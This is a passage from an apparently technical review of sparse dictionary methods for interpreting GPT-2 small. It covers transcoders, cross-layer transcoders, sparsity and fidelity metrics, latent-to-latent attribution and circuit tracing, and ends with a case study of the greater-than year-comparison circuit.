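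This convenience depends on the extra assumption that the transcoder computes the MLP's output in the same way the MLP does. An SAE's reconstruction can be compared with a vector that GPT-2 small produced, but a transcoder might match the MLP's output and still compute it differently. Some latents may also add little to the model's own units. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (2026), whose experiments include Google's Gemma 3 4B, argues that many transcoder latents are "neurons in disguise".

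### Cross-layer transcoders

With a separate transcoder for every MLP, similar latents often appear in several layers. A circuit diagram then contains a chain of near-duplicates. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, address this with a cross-layer transcoder (CLT), in which a latent reads the stream at one layer but can contribute to the MLP outputs of that layer and every later one. If aⱼ holds the activations of the latents in layer j, the reconstruction of MLP ℓ's output is

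ŷ_ℓ = W₁→ℓ a₁ + W₂→ℓ a₂ + … + Wℓ→ℓ aℓ.

One latent has a different writing direction for each layer it writes to, so its effect can change along the way. All the layers train together, and the loss adds up their squared errors. For each latent i, Ameisen and colleagues add the penalty

λ tanh(c · ‖Wᵢ‖ · aᵢ),

where Wᵢ is all of the latent's writing directions joined into one vector, and c is another constant that the researcher chooses. Including the length of Wᵢ closes the loophole of longer directions and smaller activations. The tanh function rises from 0 and levels off at 1, so making a strong activation stronger costs almost nothing, and the penalty does less to shrink it. Ameisen and colleagues also replace the ReLU with a JumpReLU, which sets a reading to zero if it is below a threshold and otherwise passes it on unchanged.

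Goodfire's *Replicating Circuit Tracing for a Simple Known Mechanism* applies the method to GPT-2 small, with an ordinary ReLU and 100 million training tokens. The CLT has 49,152 latents in each layer, or 589,824 in all. Layer 0's latents have 12 sets of writing directions, layer 1's have 11, and so on, for a total of 78 sets. The decoder alone therefore has about 2.9 billion parameters, more than 20 times as many as GPT-2 small.

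Training a CLT takes more compute and storage for larger models. In *CLT-Forge*, Draye, Palit and colleagues (2026) trained one for Llama-3.2-1B, a model with about a billion parameters, in 17 hours on eight H100 processors. The training activations would have taken up about 20 terabytes, but they compressed them to about 4. They report that CLTs account for roughly 70% to 80% of the variance in the MLP outputs of both this model and GPT-2.

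Replacing every MLP at once is a harder test, because errors in one layer alter the inputs to the next. Ameisen and colleagues did this in their own 18-layer model. With the largest CLT, the altered model's top prediction matched the original's on 50% of prompts. The prompts excluded cases the original model got wrong and easy cases, where it was more than 80% confident. CLTs did better on this measure than separate transcoders with the same total number of latents. Goodfire reports 59% token accuracy for GPT-2 small, with 79 active latents on average, and considers this consistent with the earlier result.

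Skipping layers can also hide steps in a circuit. In the greater-than circuit, MLP 8 works mostly through MLPs 9 to 11. A CLT could represent this as latents in layer 8 writing directly to the outputs of those three layers. It might then predict the same years while leaving out the intermediate steps. Ameisen and colleagues acknowledge that their replacement model may use different mechanisms from the original, so they test its predictions by changing the original model's activations.

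### Measuring sparsity and fidelity

Two numbers appear in nearly every report on a dictionary. The first is L0, the average number of latents active on a token. In the three-latent example above, L0 would be 1 if every token were like (3, 4). A low L0 makes a circuit easier to read but usually reduces accuracy.

The second number, loss recovered, measures accuracy by its effect on the model. Researchers replace the original activation with the reconstruction, let the rest of the model run, and measure the loss on next-token prediction. They compare it with the loss of the intact model and the loss when the activation is set to zero:

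loss recovered = 1 − (loss with reconstruction − original loss) / (loss with zero − original loss).

A perfect reconstruction scores 100%, and one that is always zero scores 0%. Kissane and colleagues aimed for an L0 of about 20 and a loss recovered of about 80%. Their results for the attention layers of GPT-2 small were:

| Layer | L0 | Loss recovered |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3 | 99% |
| 1 | 20 | 78% |
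| 2 | 16 | 90% |
| 3 | 15 | 84% |
| 4 | 15 | 88% |
| 5 | 20 | 85% |
| 6 | 19 | 82% |
| 7 | 19 | 83% |
| 8 | 20 | 76% |
| 9 | 21 | 83% |
| 10 | 16 | 85% |
| 11 | 8 | 89% |

Layer 0 is the easiest to reconstruct, probably because its heads have only the token and position embeddings to work with. Layer 8 is the hardest, and its SAE fails to recover about a quarter of the loss. This matters for the IOI circuit because two of the four S-inhibition heads are in that layer. These figures are averages over ordinary text, and a dictionary can do better or worse on a narrow task. Before using their SAEs for layers 5 and 6 on IOI, Kissane and colleagues checked the reconstructions again on IOI prompts.

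Loss recovered is a poor metric for comparing SAEs at different places in the model. Suppose the original loss is 3.0. Setting one attention layer to zero raises it to 4.0, and using an SAE there raises it to 3.2, so the SAE scores 80%. Setting the whole residual stream to zero might raise the loss to 13.0. A residual-stream SAE that raises it to 3.5 then scores 95%, even though it increases the loss by more than twice as much as the attention SAE.

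Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024) give an example from the much larger GPT-4 in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*. Their largest SAE, with 16 million latents, had a loss recovered of 98.2%, but the loss with the SAE in place was what they would expect from a model trained with only 10% of GPT-4's compute. Kissane and colleagues recommend also reporting the raw losses, and note that replacing activations with their average may be a fairer baseline than replacing them with zero.

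Dunefsky and colleagues used raw losses to compare transcoders with SAEs. They trained both with 24,576 latents on GPT-2 small, using 60 million tokens and a range of λ values, and then replaced the MLP's output with each one's. At a given level of sparsity, the transcoders matched or beat the SAEs. The same was true in two larger models, Pythia-410M and Pythia-1.4B, where the gap seemed to widen. This is a good result for transcoders, since an SAE receives the vector it has to rebuild, while a transcoder has to predict that vector from the MLP's input.

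The comparison may have favoured the transcoders, though. Dunefsky and colleagues had limited computing resources, so they tuned the learning rate, which sets the size of each training step, on transcoders and used the same rate for the SAEs. They concede that SAEs might have outperformed transcoders with better settings. The experiment is good evidence that transcoders can be at least as accurate as SAEs, but weaker evidence that they are more accurate.

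### Choosing the width and the number of active latents

Finding a λ that gives the desired L0 takes trial and error. Gao and colleagues replaced the penalty with TopK, which keeps the k largest readings on each token and sets the rest to zero. In the example above, the readings before biases are −1, −2 and 5. With k = 1, only the 5 remains, and the reconstruction is exactly (3, 4). The squared error is the only loss, so no penalty shrinks the activation.

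On the layer 8 residual stream of GPT-2 small, TopK SAEs reconstructed activations better than ReLU SAEs with the same number of latents and the same L0, and they harmed the model's predictions less. The drawback of TopK is that it assigns k latents to every token, even when three would be enough, as in the attention output of layer 0, or when many more would help. A threshold such as JumpReLU lets the number vary between tokens.

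Gao and colleagues also varied the width and k separately. They looked for the single latent that best predicted each of 61 yes-or-no properties, such as whether a text is positive. Wider dictionaries generally did better. Raising k improved the predictions at first and then made them worse. At k = 512, close to the 768 dimensions of the stream, many latents were active on a large share of tokens. Simple word patterns described latents best when the dictionary was wide and k was small. But with a larger k, ablating a latent affected fewer of the model's output scores. The best k therefore depends on whether short descriptions or isolated effects matter more.

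In Gao and colleagues' 2024 experiments, the other quality measures also generally improved with width. Ameisen and colleagues found in 2025 that adding latents to CLTs made the replacement model agree with the original more often. However, a wider dictionary may split a latent into several narrower ones, leaving more units to examine, so the widest dictionary is not necessarily the best for studying a circuit.

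Wider dictionaries are also harder to train. For GPT-2 small, Gao and colleagues found that the number of training tokens needed grows roughly as the 0.6th power of the number of latents, so doubling the width takes about 1.5 times as many tokens. Large dictionaries also accumulate dead latents, which stop activating during training and never recover. Without countermeasures, up to 90% of latents died in some of their runs. Gao and colleagues reduced the share to 7% in the 16-million-latent SAE by starting each latent with matching reading and writing directions and adding a second loss that trains dead latents to predict what the active ones miss.

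### Matching the dictionary to the circuit

For GPT-2 small, researchers have already trained dictionaries for each of the main locations.

| Work | What the latents rebuild | Layers | Latents per layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bloom | Residual stream | All 12 | 24,576 |
| Gao and colleagues | Residual stream | Layer 8 | Several sizes, including 131,072 |
| Kissane and colleagues | Attention output, before the output matrix | All 12 | 24,576, or 49,152 in layers 5 and 7 |
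| Dunefsky and colleagues | MLP output, from the MLP's input | All 12 | 24,576 |
| Goodfire | MLP outputs of the same and later layers | All 12 | 49,152 |

Bloom, Kissane and colleagues, and Dunefsky and colleagues all trained their dictionaries on 128-token stretches of text, and Gao and colleagues used 64-token stretches. Both lengths are more than enough for the IOI and greater-than prompts, but GPT-2 small can read 1,024 tokens, so the dictionaries may have missed features that depend on more distant text.

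A residual-stream SAE is the natural choice for testing whether the last position of an IOI prompt carries the signal that "John" occurred twice. An attention-output SAE is better for finding which heads wrote that signal, and for studying induction, because it connects each latent to heads. Transcoders fit best for the greater-than circuit, where the unsolved part is how MLPs 8 to 11 turn a start year into scores for later years. Separate transcoders keep the four MLPs' steps apart, while a CLT gives a smaller diagram that may merge them, so separate transcoders are the better starting point when the order of the steps matters. They also train quickly, at about half an hour each for GPT-2 small.

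None of these dictionaries directly explains why a head attends to one position and not another. Kissane et al., Dunefsky et al. and Ameisen et al. all take the attention pattern as given when they trace information through a head. In IOI, this leaves out a central step, because the S-inhibition heads work by changing where the name movers attend. A dictionary can identify the signal that the S-inhibition heads write, but showing how it changes the name movers' queries takes a separate analysis.

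## Tracing how one latent drives another

A dictionary gives researchers a list of latents, but to describe a circuit they also need to know which latents activate which others, and how strongly. Links between transcoder latents are the simplest to calculate because each one reads from the residual stream and writes back to it.

### The link between two transcoder latents

Take a latent A and a latent B in a later layer, both at the same token. B's activation is

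ReLU(e_B · x + b_B),

where x is the stream entering B's MLP, e_B is the direction B reads (its encoder vector) and b_B is its bias. Because the stream is a running sum, B's reading, e_B · x, is also a sum, with one term for the embeddings and one for each earlier head and MLP. If a transcoder approximates an earlier MLP well, researchers can split that MLP's term into one term per latent. Dunefsky and colleagues take A's term as its attribution to B:

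attribution = a_A × (d_A · e_B),

where a_A is A's activation and d_A is the direction A writes (its decoder vector).

In an invented example, latent B reads the direction (1, 1), has a bias of −1 and receives input from only three earlier latents. The link from each earlier latent to B is the dot product of the direction that latent writes and the direction B reads.

| Earlier latent | Writes | Link to B | Activation on prompt 1 | Attribution | Activation on prompt 2 | Attribution |
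|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | (1, 1) | 2 | 3 | 6 | 1 | 2 |
| C | (1, −2) | −1 | 1 | −1 | 2 | −2 |
| D | (1, −1) | 0 | 5 | 0 | 5 | 0 |

On prompt 1 the attributions add up to 5, so B's activation is 4 after the bias. On prompt 2 they cancel out and B is inactive. The activations change with the prompt, but the links depend only on the transcoders' weights, so they are the same for all text. A always pushes B up, C always pushes it down, and D never affects it directly.

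Researchers can use the fixed links to answer questions that a single prompt can't, such as whether English surnames would activate a latent as Polish ones do. They can compare the latent's links to a Polish-surname latent and an English-surname latent without running the model. A strong link may still have little effect if the earlier latent is almost never active on the relevant text.

An attribution also differs from the effect of an ablation. Ablating A on prompt 1 removes 6 from B's reading, but B's activation falls only from 4 to 0 because the ReLU stops it there. If C is in a layer between A and B, the ablation could also change C's activation.

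The model rescales the residual stream before each MLP, which slightly complicates the formula. Dunefsky and colleagues measure how much this changes the stream's length on the prompt, treat that scale as a constant, and multiply the attributions by it. All contributions to B at one token share this scale, so their ranking stays the same, but their sizes are harder to compare between prompts.

### Why SAE latents do not allow the same split

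Now suppose that A and B are SAE latents on opposite sides of an MLP. A standard estimate of A's attribution multiplies its activation by a gradient, the rate at which B changes as A changes:

a_A × (∂a_B/∂y) × (∂y/∂a_A),

where y is the MLP's output. The last factor depends on the slope of every neuron's curve at that moment, and therefore on the prompt, as with the neuron ReLU(u + v − 1) in the previous section.

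Ge, Zhu and colleagues (2024) argue in *Automatically Identifying Local and Global Circuits with Linear Computation Graphs* that transcoders avoid this problem, even though they also contain ReLUs. With SAEs, the nonlinearity is in the links between latents, whereas a transcoder has it inside the latents, which are sparse and often interpretable, and the links are plain multiplications. A researcher asking why B is active can therefore add up its inputs and only then apply the ReLU.

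### Through an attention head

B may also depend on latents at earlier tokens, whose information reaches it through attention heads. A head multiplies the stream at each source token by a fixed matrix W, which combines its value and output steps, and weights the result by the attention weight α. The attribution of a latent A at the source token is then

α × a_A × (e_B · W d_A).

If the attention weight is 0.5, A's activation is 4 and the dot product is 1.5, A adds 0.5 × 4 × 1.5 = 3 to B's reading. Only the attention weight and the activation depend on the prompt. This calculation holds the attention weight fixed at its value on the prompt.

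Kissane and colleagues use the same idea for their attention-output SAEs and call it direct feature attribution. Each latent's pre-activation is computed from the concatenated outputs of a layer's 12 heads, so it splits into 12 terms, one per head. Unlike the shares in weight-based head attribution, these terms measure each head's contribution on a particular prompt. Since each head's output is a weighted average over positions, the pre-activation also splits by source token.

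One example is the text "Amanda Heyman, professional photographer. She". At "She", a latent in the layer 3 attention output draws on the token "anda". Bloom's residual-stream SAE breaks down the information the head reads from that token into latents, including one for names ending in "anda" and another that responds to "Amanda" and raises the scores of surnames.

### Connecting latents to the vocabulary

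De-embedding shows which tokens would activate a latent. The dot product of a token's embedding vector with the direction the latent reads is that token's direct contribution to the latent's pre-activation. Dunefsky and colleagues ranked all the tokens by this contribution for one latent in layer 0, and the highest were "oglu", "owsky", "zyk", "chenko" and "kowski". Without running the model on any text, they concluded that the latent responds to Eastern European surnames, mainly Polish ones.

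The ranking covers only the direct route from the embedding. This is a good approximation in layer 0, where little else has been computed, but a latent in layer 8 depends mostly on the output of earlier layers. For later latents, Dunefsky and colleagues therefore find the layer 0 latents with the strongest fixed links to them and de-embed those. They can also include a head's matrix W in the calculation, which shows what tokens would activate the latent if that head attended to them.

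Direct logit attribution measures a latent's direct effect on a token's score, rather than on another latent. It is the latent's activation times the dot product of the latent's output direction and the vector the model uses to score that token. For example, a latent with an activation of 3 and a dot product of 0.5 with the vector for "38" adds 1.5 to the score of "38", before the final rescaling. This calculation leaves out effects through later layers, so a latent that mainly drives other latents can be important even if its direct logit attribution is small.

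### Searching for a whole circuit

A circuit usually has several steps, so researchers repeat the calculation backwards from the latent they want to explain. Suppose latent A has a link of 2 to B, and an earlier latent E has an activation of 2 and a link of 1 to A. E adds 2 to A's reading, and through A it adds 2 × 2 = 4 to B's. To do this for every possible source at once, Dunefsky and colleagues replace the direction they are explaining with a new one at each step:

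- after passing back through a transcoder latent A, the new direction is (f · d_A) e_A;
- after passing back through a head, it is α Wᵀ f,

where f is the old direction and Wᵀ is the transpose of W. The dot product of the new direction with any earlier component's output is that component's attribution along the path.

A latent in layer 8 has 196,608 transcoder latents in the layers below it, so following every path would be impractical. Instead, the search works in rounds. It first computes the attributions of all the earlier latents, heads and embeddings to the target and keeps the N highest. It then extends each of these paths by one step and again keeps the N highest. After a chosen number of rounds, it merges the paths into a graph. A node's attribution is the sum of the attributions of the distinct paths that begin there. If several paths share a stretch ending at the target, that stretch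 counts only once.

This greedy pruning may drop a source in the first round if it works through many weak routes, even if its total contribution is large. The published procedure also keeps the highest values rather than those largest in magnitude, so it drops latents that strongly inhibit the target. The resulting graph is therefore better at showing why a latent is active than what could have suppressed it.

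Kissane and colleagues trace attention latents similarly. They split a latent's activation by source token, then split the residual stream at that token into Bloom's latents. They attribute those latents to earlier components and split the earlier attention outputs into latents again. On "So Dave is a really good friend isn't", they find that information about "Dave" reaches the end of the text through "is". They can't trace back through an MLP because they have no transcoders for that step.

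### Identifying a latent without reading its text

A traced circuit can look convincing because the researcher already knows what the latent responds to. Dunefsky and colleagues guarded against this with nine blind case studies of randomly chosen latents in the layer 8 transcoder. They could use activations and attributions on real prompts, but refer to the prompts and tokens only by number. They could also use prompt-independent information, including de-embeddings. Once they had a hypothesis, they read the texts that activated the latent most.

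A search of 12,800 prompts found 11 on which latent 355's activation exceeded 11. The trace started from token 37 of one of these prompts, where the activation was 11.91, and pointed to several positions.

| Position | Contributing latents | What they led to | Actual token |
|---|---|---|---|
| 31 | 10109 in layer 0 | Opening brackets | ( |
| 35 | 21046 in layer 6 | Eastern European and English surnames, through links to two layer 0 latents | , |
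| 36 | 13196 in layer 0 | Years such as 1973 and 1967 | 1969 |
| 37 | 9188 and 16632 in layer 0, 11831 in layer 6 | Semicolons | ; |

The pattern of an opening bracket, some unknown tokens, a surname, a year and a semicolon suggested a citation. On a second prompt, they again found a semicolon, a bracket and a year, along with a latent whose top tokens included "Accessed", "Neuroscience" and "Springer". They guessed that latent 355 responds to semicolons in academic citations. The first prompt turned out to contain "(Poeck, 1969; Rinn, 1984)", and they found no unrelated text among the top examples. Latent 355 is therefore a real example of the semicolon-in-citation unit discussed earlier as a test of what counts as monosemantic.

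They wrongly inferred that token 35 was part of a surname, when it is the comma after "Poeck". One possible explanation is that attention had already copied information about the name to the comma. The search found no comma latent, although many of the top examples had a comma before the year. To check whether the search had missed one, they compared "(Leisman, 1976;" with "(Leisman 1976;". The activations were 12.48 and 12.13, so the comma makes little difference.

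Layer 0 latents often respond to a single token, so de-embedding the active ones can reveal much of the prompt. This made the study less blind than its rules suggest. In seven of the nine studies, the researchers therefore also avoided looking at which layer 0 latents were active. They counted three of these seven as clear successes on describable properties, such as "though" or "although" at the start of a clause. In a fourth success, they correctly guessed that a latent was largely uninterpretable. Another guess was mostly right and two failed. One failed guess was "biology" as a subject of study, but the latent also responded to chemistry, psychology and economics.

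The researchers counted five successes, two near misses and two failures. In the other failure, their guess of phrases like "with a total estimated" fitted many of the top examples but few of the weaker ones. Because the guesses could fail, and some did, the successes are good evidence that attributions contain information about what activates a latent. The evidence is strongest for high activations, where the researchers chose their prompts.

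### What the transcoders miss

The comma test also showed a problem with the transcoders. When Dunefsky and colleagues replaced all the earlier MLPs with transcoders, latent 355's activation fell from about 12 to about 5 on both versions of the citation, which the replacement model still detected. This drop does not directly measure what the traced circuit misses, because the search uses activations from the original model, whereas in the replacement model, errors in early layers also change the inputs to later ones.

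The errors can affect meaning as well as strength. A second latent, 235, responds to "caught", but much more strongly when the word is a participle, which the blind study did not identify.

| Text | Original model | With transcoders |
|---|---|---|
| He was caught | 19.97 | 16.45 |
| He caught the ball | 0.81 | 9.00 |

The latent's original activation is about 25 times as high for the participle, but less than twice as high with transcoders. A circuit that leaves out the reconstruction error would therefore explain why the latent responds to "caught" but miss most of the grammatical distinction.

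Researchers disagree about how to handle this error in a circuit. Ge and colleagues remove it, because they cannot interpret it. They then score each remaining latent v by its attribution to a target t, such as a later latent or an output score:

attribution = a_v × (∂a_t/∂a_v).

The gradient here covers every route from v to t. Ge and colleagues use a method they call hierarchical attribution, which deletes each latent that scores below a threshold as soon as the backward pass reaches it, so that routes through it don't count toward the scores of anything earlier in the model. A standard method would compute all the scores in one backward pass before deleting any latents.

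Suppose an early latent contributes 0.8 to the target, 0.4 through each of two later latents. With a threshold of 0.5, the standard method deletes both later latents but keeps the early one, even though it no longer has a route to the target. Hierarchical attribution removes all three. On 20 IOI prompts, circuits from hierarchical attribution recovered more of the output score than standard circuits of the same size.

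After pruning, the target's activation in the remaining graph equals the sum of the attributions of its starting points, the token and position embeddings. Ge and colleagues can therefore score a circuit without ablating anything, and backup heads like those in the IOI circuit cannot distort the score. But the score describes only the pruned graph, which already excludes the errors, and does not show what GPT-2 small would do if the rest of the model were missing.

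The attribution graphs of Ameisen and colleagues include error nodes, each of which holds the difference between an MLP's real output and the transcoder's reconstruction of it on a given prompt. Error nodes contribute to later latents, but the graph doesn't trace what caused them. If a latent's reading is 12 and the known latents supply 5, the graph can assign the other 7 to error nodes. The contributions then add up to the original model's reading, and a reader can see how much of it is unexplained.

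*circuit-tracer*, an open-source library for making these graphs, computes the direct effect of each active latent, error node and input token on every later latent and output score. It also lets users set latents to chosen values and see how the model's output changes. This second step is important because an edge describes only the replacement model. In that model, if latent A's activation changed slightly and everything else on the prompt stayed the same, latent B's reading would change by that amount times the strength of the link from A to B.

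### From one prompt to many

An attribution graph describes a single prompt, and even prompts that contain the same pattern can have different graphs. For example, information about the year reached latent 355 through head 5.6 on the first citation and through head 2.9 on the second. Ge and colleagues also acknowledge that their circuits may not generalise beyond the inputs they studied.

Yin, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Scalable Circuit Learning for Interpreting Large Language Models*, estimate links from many sentences at once. Their method, CircuitLasso, uses regression to predict each latent's activation from the latents in the layer before it. If the matrix Z holds the earlier layer's activations and Z′ the later layer's, the method chooses the coefficients A that minimise

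‖Z′ − AᵀZ‖² + λ‖A‖₁.

As in an SAE's loss, the second term favours sparsity, here by pushing most of the coefficients to zero. Each remaining coefficient is an edge in the circuit.

Yin and colleagues applied this to GPT-2 small, using 8,551 sentences that linguists had labelled as grammatical or ungrammatical. They used OpenAI's SAEs for all 12 layers, with 32,768 latents each, and averaged each latent's activation over the tokens in a sentence. In the resulting circuit, some concepts, such as words ending in "-self", continued through several layers.

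These edges are much weaker evidence of causation than attributions. A coefficient shows that one latent helps predict another across sentences, but both may depend on something that the regression leaves out. For example, the circuit linked a latent for hunger and thirst to a "-self" latent in the next layer. Yin and colleagues call this link spurious and suggest that the two concepts often occur in the same sentences, as in one of theirs, "He said that himself was hungry". Averaging over tokens before the regression hides the fact that the two latents were active on different words. *Position-aware Automatic Circuit Discovery* (Haklay, Orgad and colleagues, 2025) describes treating a circuit as the same at every position as a wider gap in circuit discovery methods.

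A layer also has nearly four times as many latents as there were sentences, so without the penalty many different sets of coefficients would fit equally well. The final edges lead to the linguists' labels, not to GPT-2 small's predictions. Even for these labels, the latents helped only a little. The best setting was right on 72.8% of test sentences, compared with 69.1% when the penalty had shrunk almost all the coefficients to zero.

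CircuitLasso's advantage is speed. On a benchmark of small transformers with known circuits, where the nodes were model components and not SAE latents, it took about a third as long as a leading gradient-based method, but found 40% of the true edges on average, compared with 49% for the other method. Yin and colleagues warn against reading the coefficients as exact causal effects. The method is best suited to suggesting links for researchers to test.

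| Method | What an edge from A to B means | Treatment of error | Text used |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hierarchical attribution | A adds this much to B's reading | Removes it | One prompt |
| Attribution graph | A adds this much to B's reading | Shows it as separate nodes | One prompt |
| CircuitLasso | A helps predict B | Leaves it in the regression's residual | Many sentences |

### Explaining where a head attends

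Attribution through a head treats its attention weights as fixed. If a latent raises an attention weight from 0.1 to 0.9, it may determine what the model predicts, but the attribution doesn't count this effect. Ge and colleagues therefore add a separate step. After tracing the circuit with the attention weights fixed, they pick out the important heads and examine which latents made them attend where they did.

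This is possible because a head computes a score for each pair of positions before turning the scores into weights. The score is the dot product of a query and a key, and both are sums over latents. Leaving out rescaling and constant terms, each pair of latents therefore contributes

a_p × a_q × (W_Q d_p · W_K d_q),

where p is a latent at the position the head attends from, q is one at the position it attends to, and W_Q and W_K are the head's query and key matrices. The part in brackets is again the same for every prompt. With activations of 2 and 3 and a dot product of 0.1, the pair adds 0.6 to the score. Researchers can then trace both latents back through earlier layers. Kissane and colleagues use a similar calculation for the route from an S-inhibition head to a name mover in the IOI circuit.

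A pair's effect on attention depends on the scores of all the positions, not just on the pair's contribution to one score. If a head divides its attention equally between two tokens, adding 1 to the first token's score raises that token's weight from 50% to 73%. If the weight is already 99%, the same addition raises it only to 99.6%.

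## Case study: the greater-than circuit

Researchers have described how GPT-2 small completes "The war lasted from 1737 to 17" in terms of neurons (2023), transcoder latents (2024), and later the latents of a cross-layer transcoder (CLT). All three accounts cover the same computation, so comparing them shows what latents add to neurons and whether neurons would have been enough.

### How to score a comparison of years

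Let YY be the last two digits of the start year and p_y the probability that the model gives to the two-digit year y. The main measure that Hanna and colleagues used is

probability difference = (sum of p_y over years after YY) − (sum of p_y over YY and earlier years).

The score runs from −1 to 1. GPT-2 small averages 81.7%, which means it assigns an average of between 82% and 91% of its probability to later years, depending on how much it gives to tokens that are not two-digit years. The score varies a good deal between prompts, with a standard deviation of 19.3 percentage points.

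A model that always answered "99" would score 100% without reading the start year. Hanna and colleagues therefore added a second measure,

cutoff sharpness = p_(YY+1) − p_(YY−1),

which compares the year just after the start with the year just before it. The model that always answers "99" would score zero on almost every prompt. GPT-2 small averages 6.0%. That may look low, but there are 62 two-digit years after 37, and an even spread would give each of them only 1.6%. GPT-2 small does better because it favours the first 15 to 20 years after the start, perhaps because the wars and dynasties in its training text rarely lasted longer.

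### Neurons with fixed profiles

One can draw a neuron's role in the task as a heatmap, with start years down the side and output years across the top. If a(YY) is the neuron's activation for a given start year and s(y) is how much its output vector favours the year y, each cell holds

a(YY) × s(y).

Every row therefore has the same profile at a different strength. A perfect greater-than comparison would look like a triangle, negative to the left of the diagonal and positive to the right. No single neuron can produce this pattern, but the sum of the ten most important neurons in MLP 10 roughly matches it.

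This account explains how the sum produces the correct result, but the heatmaps show the neurons' behavior only on prompts about years. A neuron that looks like a year detector on these prompts may respond to unrelated things in other text.

Transcoder latents have the same limitation as neurons. Each latent writes in one direction, so its heatmap is a fixed profile scaled row by row, and no single latent can compute greater-than. Latents can improve on neurons only if fewer are needed or each is easier to describe.

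### Latents for ranges of years

Dunefsky and colleagues first traced a single prompt back from the output. The most important paths went through latents in MLP 10, which earlier latents activated through head 9.1. This agrees with the original circuit, in which head 9.1 attends to the start year and has the largest direct effect of any head on the output.

They then ran all 100 prompts of the form "The war lasted from 17YY to 17" and selected the MLP 10 latents whose activation varied most. This filter is sensible because a latent with the same activation on every prompt carries no information about the start year. But it doesn't account for what the latents write, so a latent could rank highly without helping the comparison. The prompts also include a few that Hanna and colleagues had left out, such as the one for 1799, where no two-digit ending gives a later year.

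For these high-variance latents, the strongest inputs through head 9.1 came from layer 0 latents that respond to two-digit numbers, both on the prompts and in the fixed links. Dunefsky and colleagues had not expected such a clear result, since only 100 of the roughly 50,000 tokens in the vocabulary are two-digit numbers. The connection from year tokens to MLP 10 is therefore visible in the weights without running the model on any prompt.

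Dunefsky and colleagues next compared what activates each latent with what it writes. Each of the three latents with the highest variance would activate most on start years that suit its output, which raises the years after them and lowers the years before them. They concluded that MLP 10 may work, at least approximately, through a small set of latents that each respond to a range of years and raise the years after it.

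For example, a model could have ten latents, one for each decade. The latent for the thirties would be active on start years 30 to 39 and make every end year from 40 on more likely. Given 1737, it would promote only correct answers, but it would do nothing for 38 and 39, which are also correct. If all the probability went to the years it promotes, the probability difference would be 100%, but the cutoff sharpness would be zero because neither 38 nor 36 would receive any probability. Latents with overlapping ranges could produce finer steps.

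The probability difference therefore can't distinguish a coarse code for decades from an exact comparison. Of the two measures, Dunefsky and colleagues report only this one. The real model's sharp cutoff may come from their latents or from the neurons of MLP 9, which also favours exactly the years after the start.

### The top-k test and latent 5315

Dunefsky and colleagues also tested whether it takes fewer latents than neurons to describe MLP 10. They ranked the 100 highest-variance latents and, separately, the 100 highest-variance neurons. For each k from 1 to 100, they kept the top k, set everything else in the layer to zero, and measured the average probability difference.

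Below k = 24, the latents did better than the neurons. A handful of latents recovered most of the original model's performance, and matching that took many more neurons. At k = 24, the latents' score fell sharply. Dunefsky and colleagues traced the fall to the newly added latent, number 5315, which raises the scores of all the two-digit years about equally.

They suggest that this flat profile might explain the harm, but it can't be the whole explanation. The model turns scores into probabilities by taking the exponential of each score and dividing by the total. Let V be the sum of these exponentials over later years, I the sum over the start year and earlier ones, and O the sum over all other tokens. Then

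probability difference = (V − I) / (V + I + O).

A flat boost multiplies V and I by the same factor. With V = 5, I = 1 and O = 4, the difference is 40%. Doubling V and I raises it to 50%, because the year tokens take probability from the other tokens. As long as later years have more probability than earlier ones, a flat boost should increase the difference.

The rescaling step before the output is one possible cause. If latent 5315 writes a large vector that is nearly the same for all years, the residual stream's norm grows, and rescaling then shrinks the differences between years that other latents created. Alternatively, the latent may disrupt layer 11, which its direct effects on the output would not show.

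Dunefsky and colleagues also plotted the latents' scores with latent 5315 removed. This helps identify the cause of the drop, but it weakens the comparison with neurons. They found the harmful latent by looking at the test results, then repeated the test on the same prompts without it. They did not search for harmful neurons in the same way. A fair comparison would use one set of prompts to find and remove harmful units of both kinds, and another to compare the rest.

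The result below k = 24 still holds because it doesn't depend on the removal. But the removal weakens the claim that the transcoder gives a sparse, understandable picture of MLP 10. Latent 5315 is among the 24 latents that vary most with the start year, so a description of the layer that leaves it out is incomplete. In the full transcoder, lower-ranked latents may cancel its effect. If so, the top latents alone are not a good summary of how the transcoder works.

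Two other choices probably favoured the latents:

- Most latents are at zero on any given token, so setting them to zero changes little. GPT-2 small's neurons usually have small nonzero activations, so replacing about 3,000 of them with their averages would have been gentler than setting them to zero.
- Ranking neurons by variance may pick out neurons that change a lot but matter little. Hanna and colleagues found their ten by patching each neuron and measuring the effect. A ranking like theirs could have raised the neurons' curve.

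### A cross-layer transcoder on one prompt

Goodfire studied the circuit using far more latents, 589,824 across all layers, of which an average of 79 are active per token. They built an attribution graph for one prompt, "The war lasted from the year 1711 to 17". Many of the latents in the graph are at the token "11" and influence the last position, where the model makes its prediction.

To choose latents for closer study, Goodfire took the ten output tokens with the highest scores and found the 16 latents with the largest attributions to each. This gave 160 latents before they removed duplicates. They then ran about 100 prompts with different start years and drew heatmaps like those for neurons, summing each latent's writing directions for all later layers. They picked some of the clearest and most interesting latents by hand.

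| Latent | Active on start years | Effect on output years | Strongest text examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| 425104 | Most, with little pattern | Lowers years up to about 12, raises later ones, mainly those above 60 | Before larger years in passages full of dates |
| 407684 | Most, with little pattern | Lowers years below about 15, raises later ones | Before the largest number in a series, including prices and percentages |
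| 461858 | 06 to 14 | Raises years from 10 to about 30, lowers later ones | Before larger numbers between 10 and 30 |
| 349410 | 11 only | Raises years around 11 | Before numbers below 30 |
| 402486 | Below 27 | Raises low years, lowers high ones | Before numbers below 31 |
| 399423 | Odd years | Raises even years, lowers odd ones | Before the second half of pairs such as "pros and cons" |
| 475549 | Some years ending in 1 | Raises years ending in 2 | Before "2" in lists, dates and numbering |

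Latent 461858 is the closest to the range latents in the transcoder account. Goodfire suspects that other prompts would reveal many similar latents, each covering a narrow range. Latent 349410 is even narrower and looks more like a lookup-table entry for the year 11 than a comparison.

Latent 402486, the 14th most influential of 137, pushes predictions towards low years, and Goodfire describes it as an inverse greater-than mechanism. This push is reasonable for a war starting in 1711, because the model favours years soon after the start. The latent correctly raises 1715 and lowers implausible answers such as 1790. For a start in 1725, it would make predictions worse, because many of the low years it raises are too early. A latent that seems to work against the task may therefore help to set the length of the war, much as MLP 11 does in the original account.

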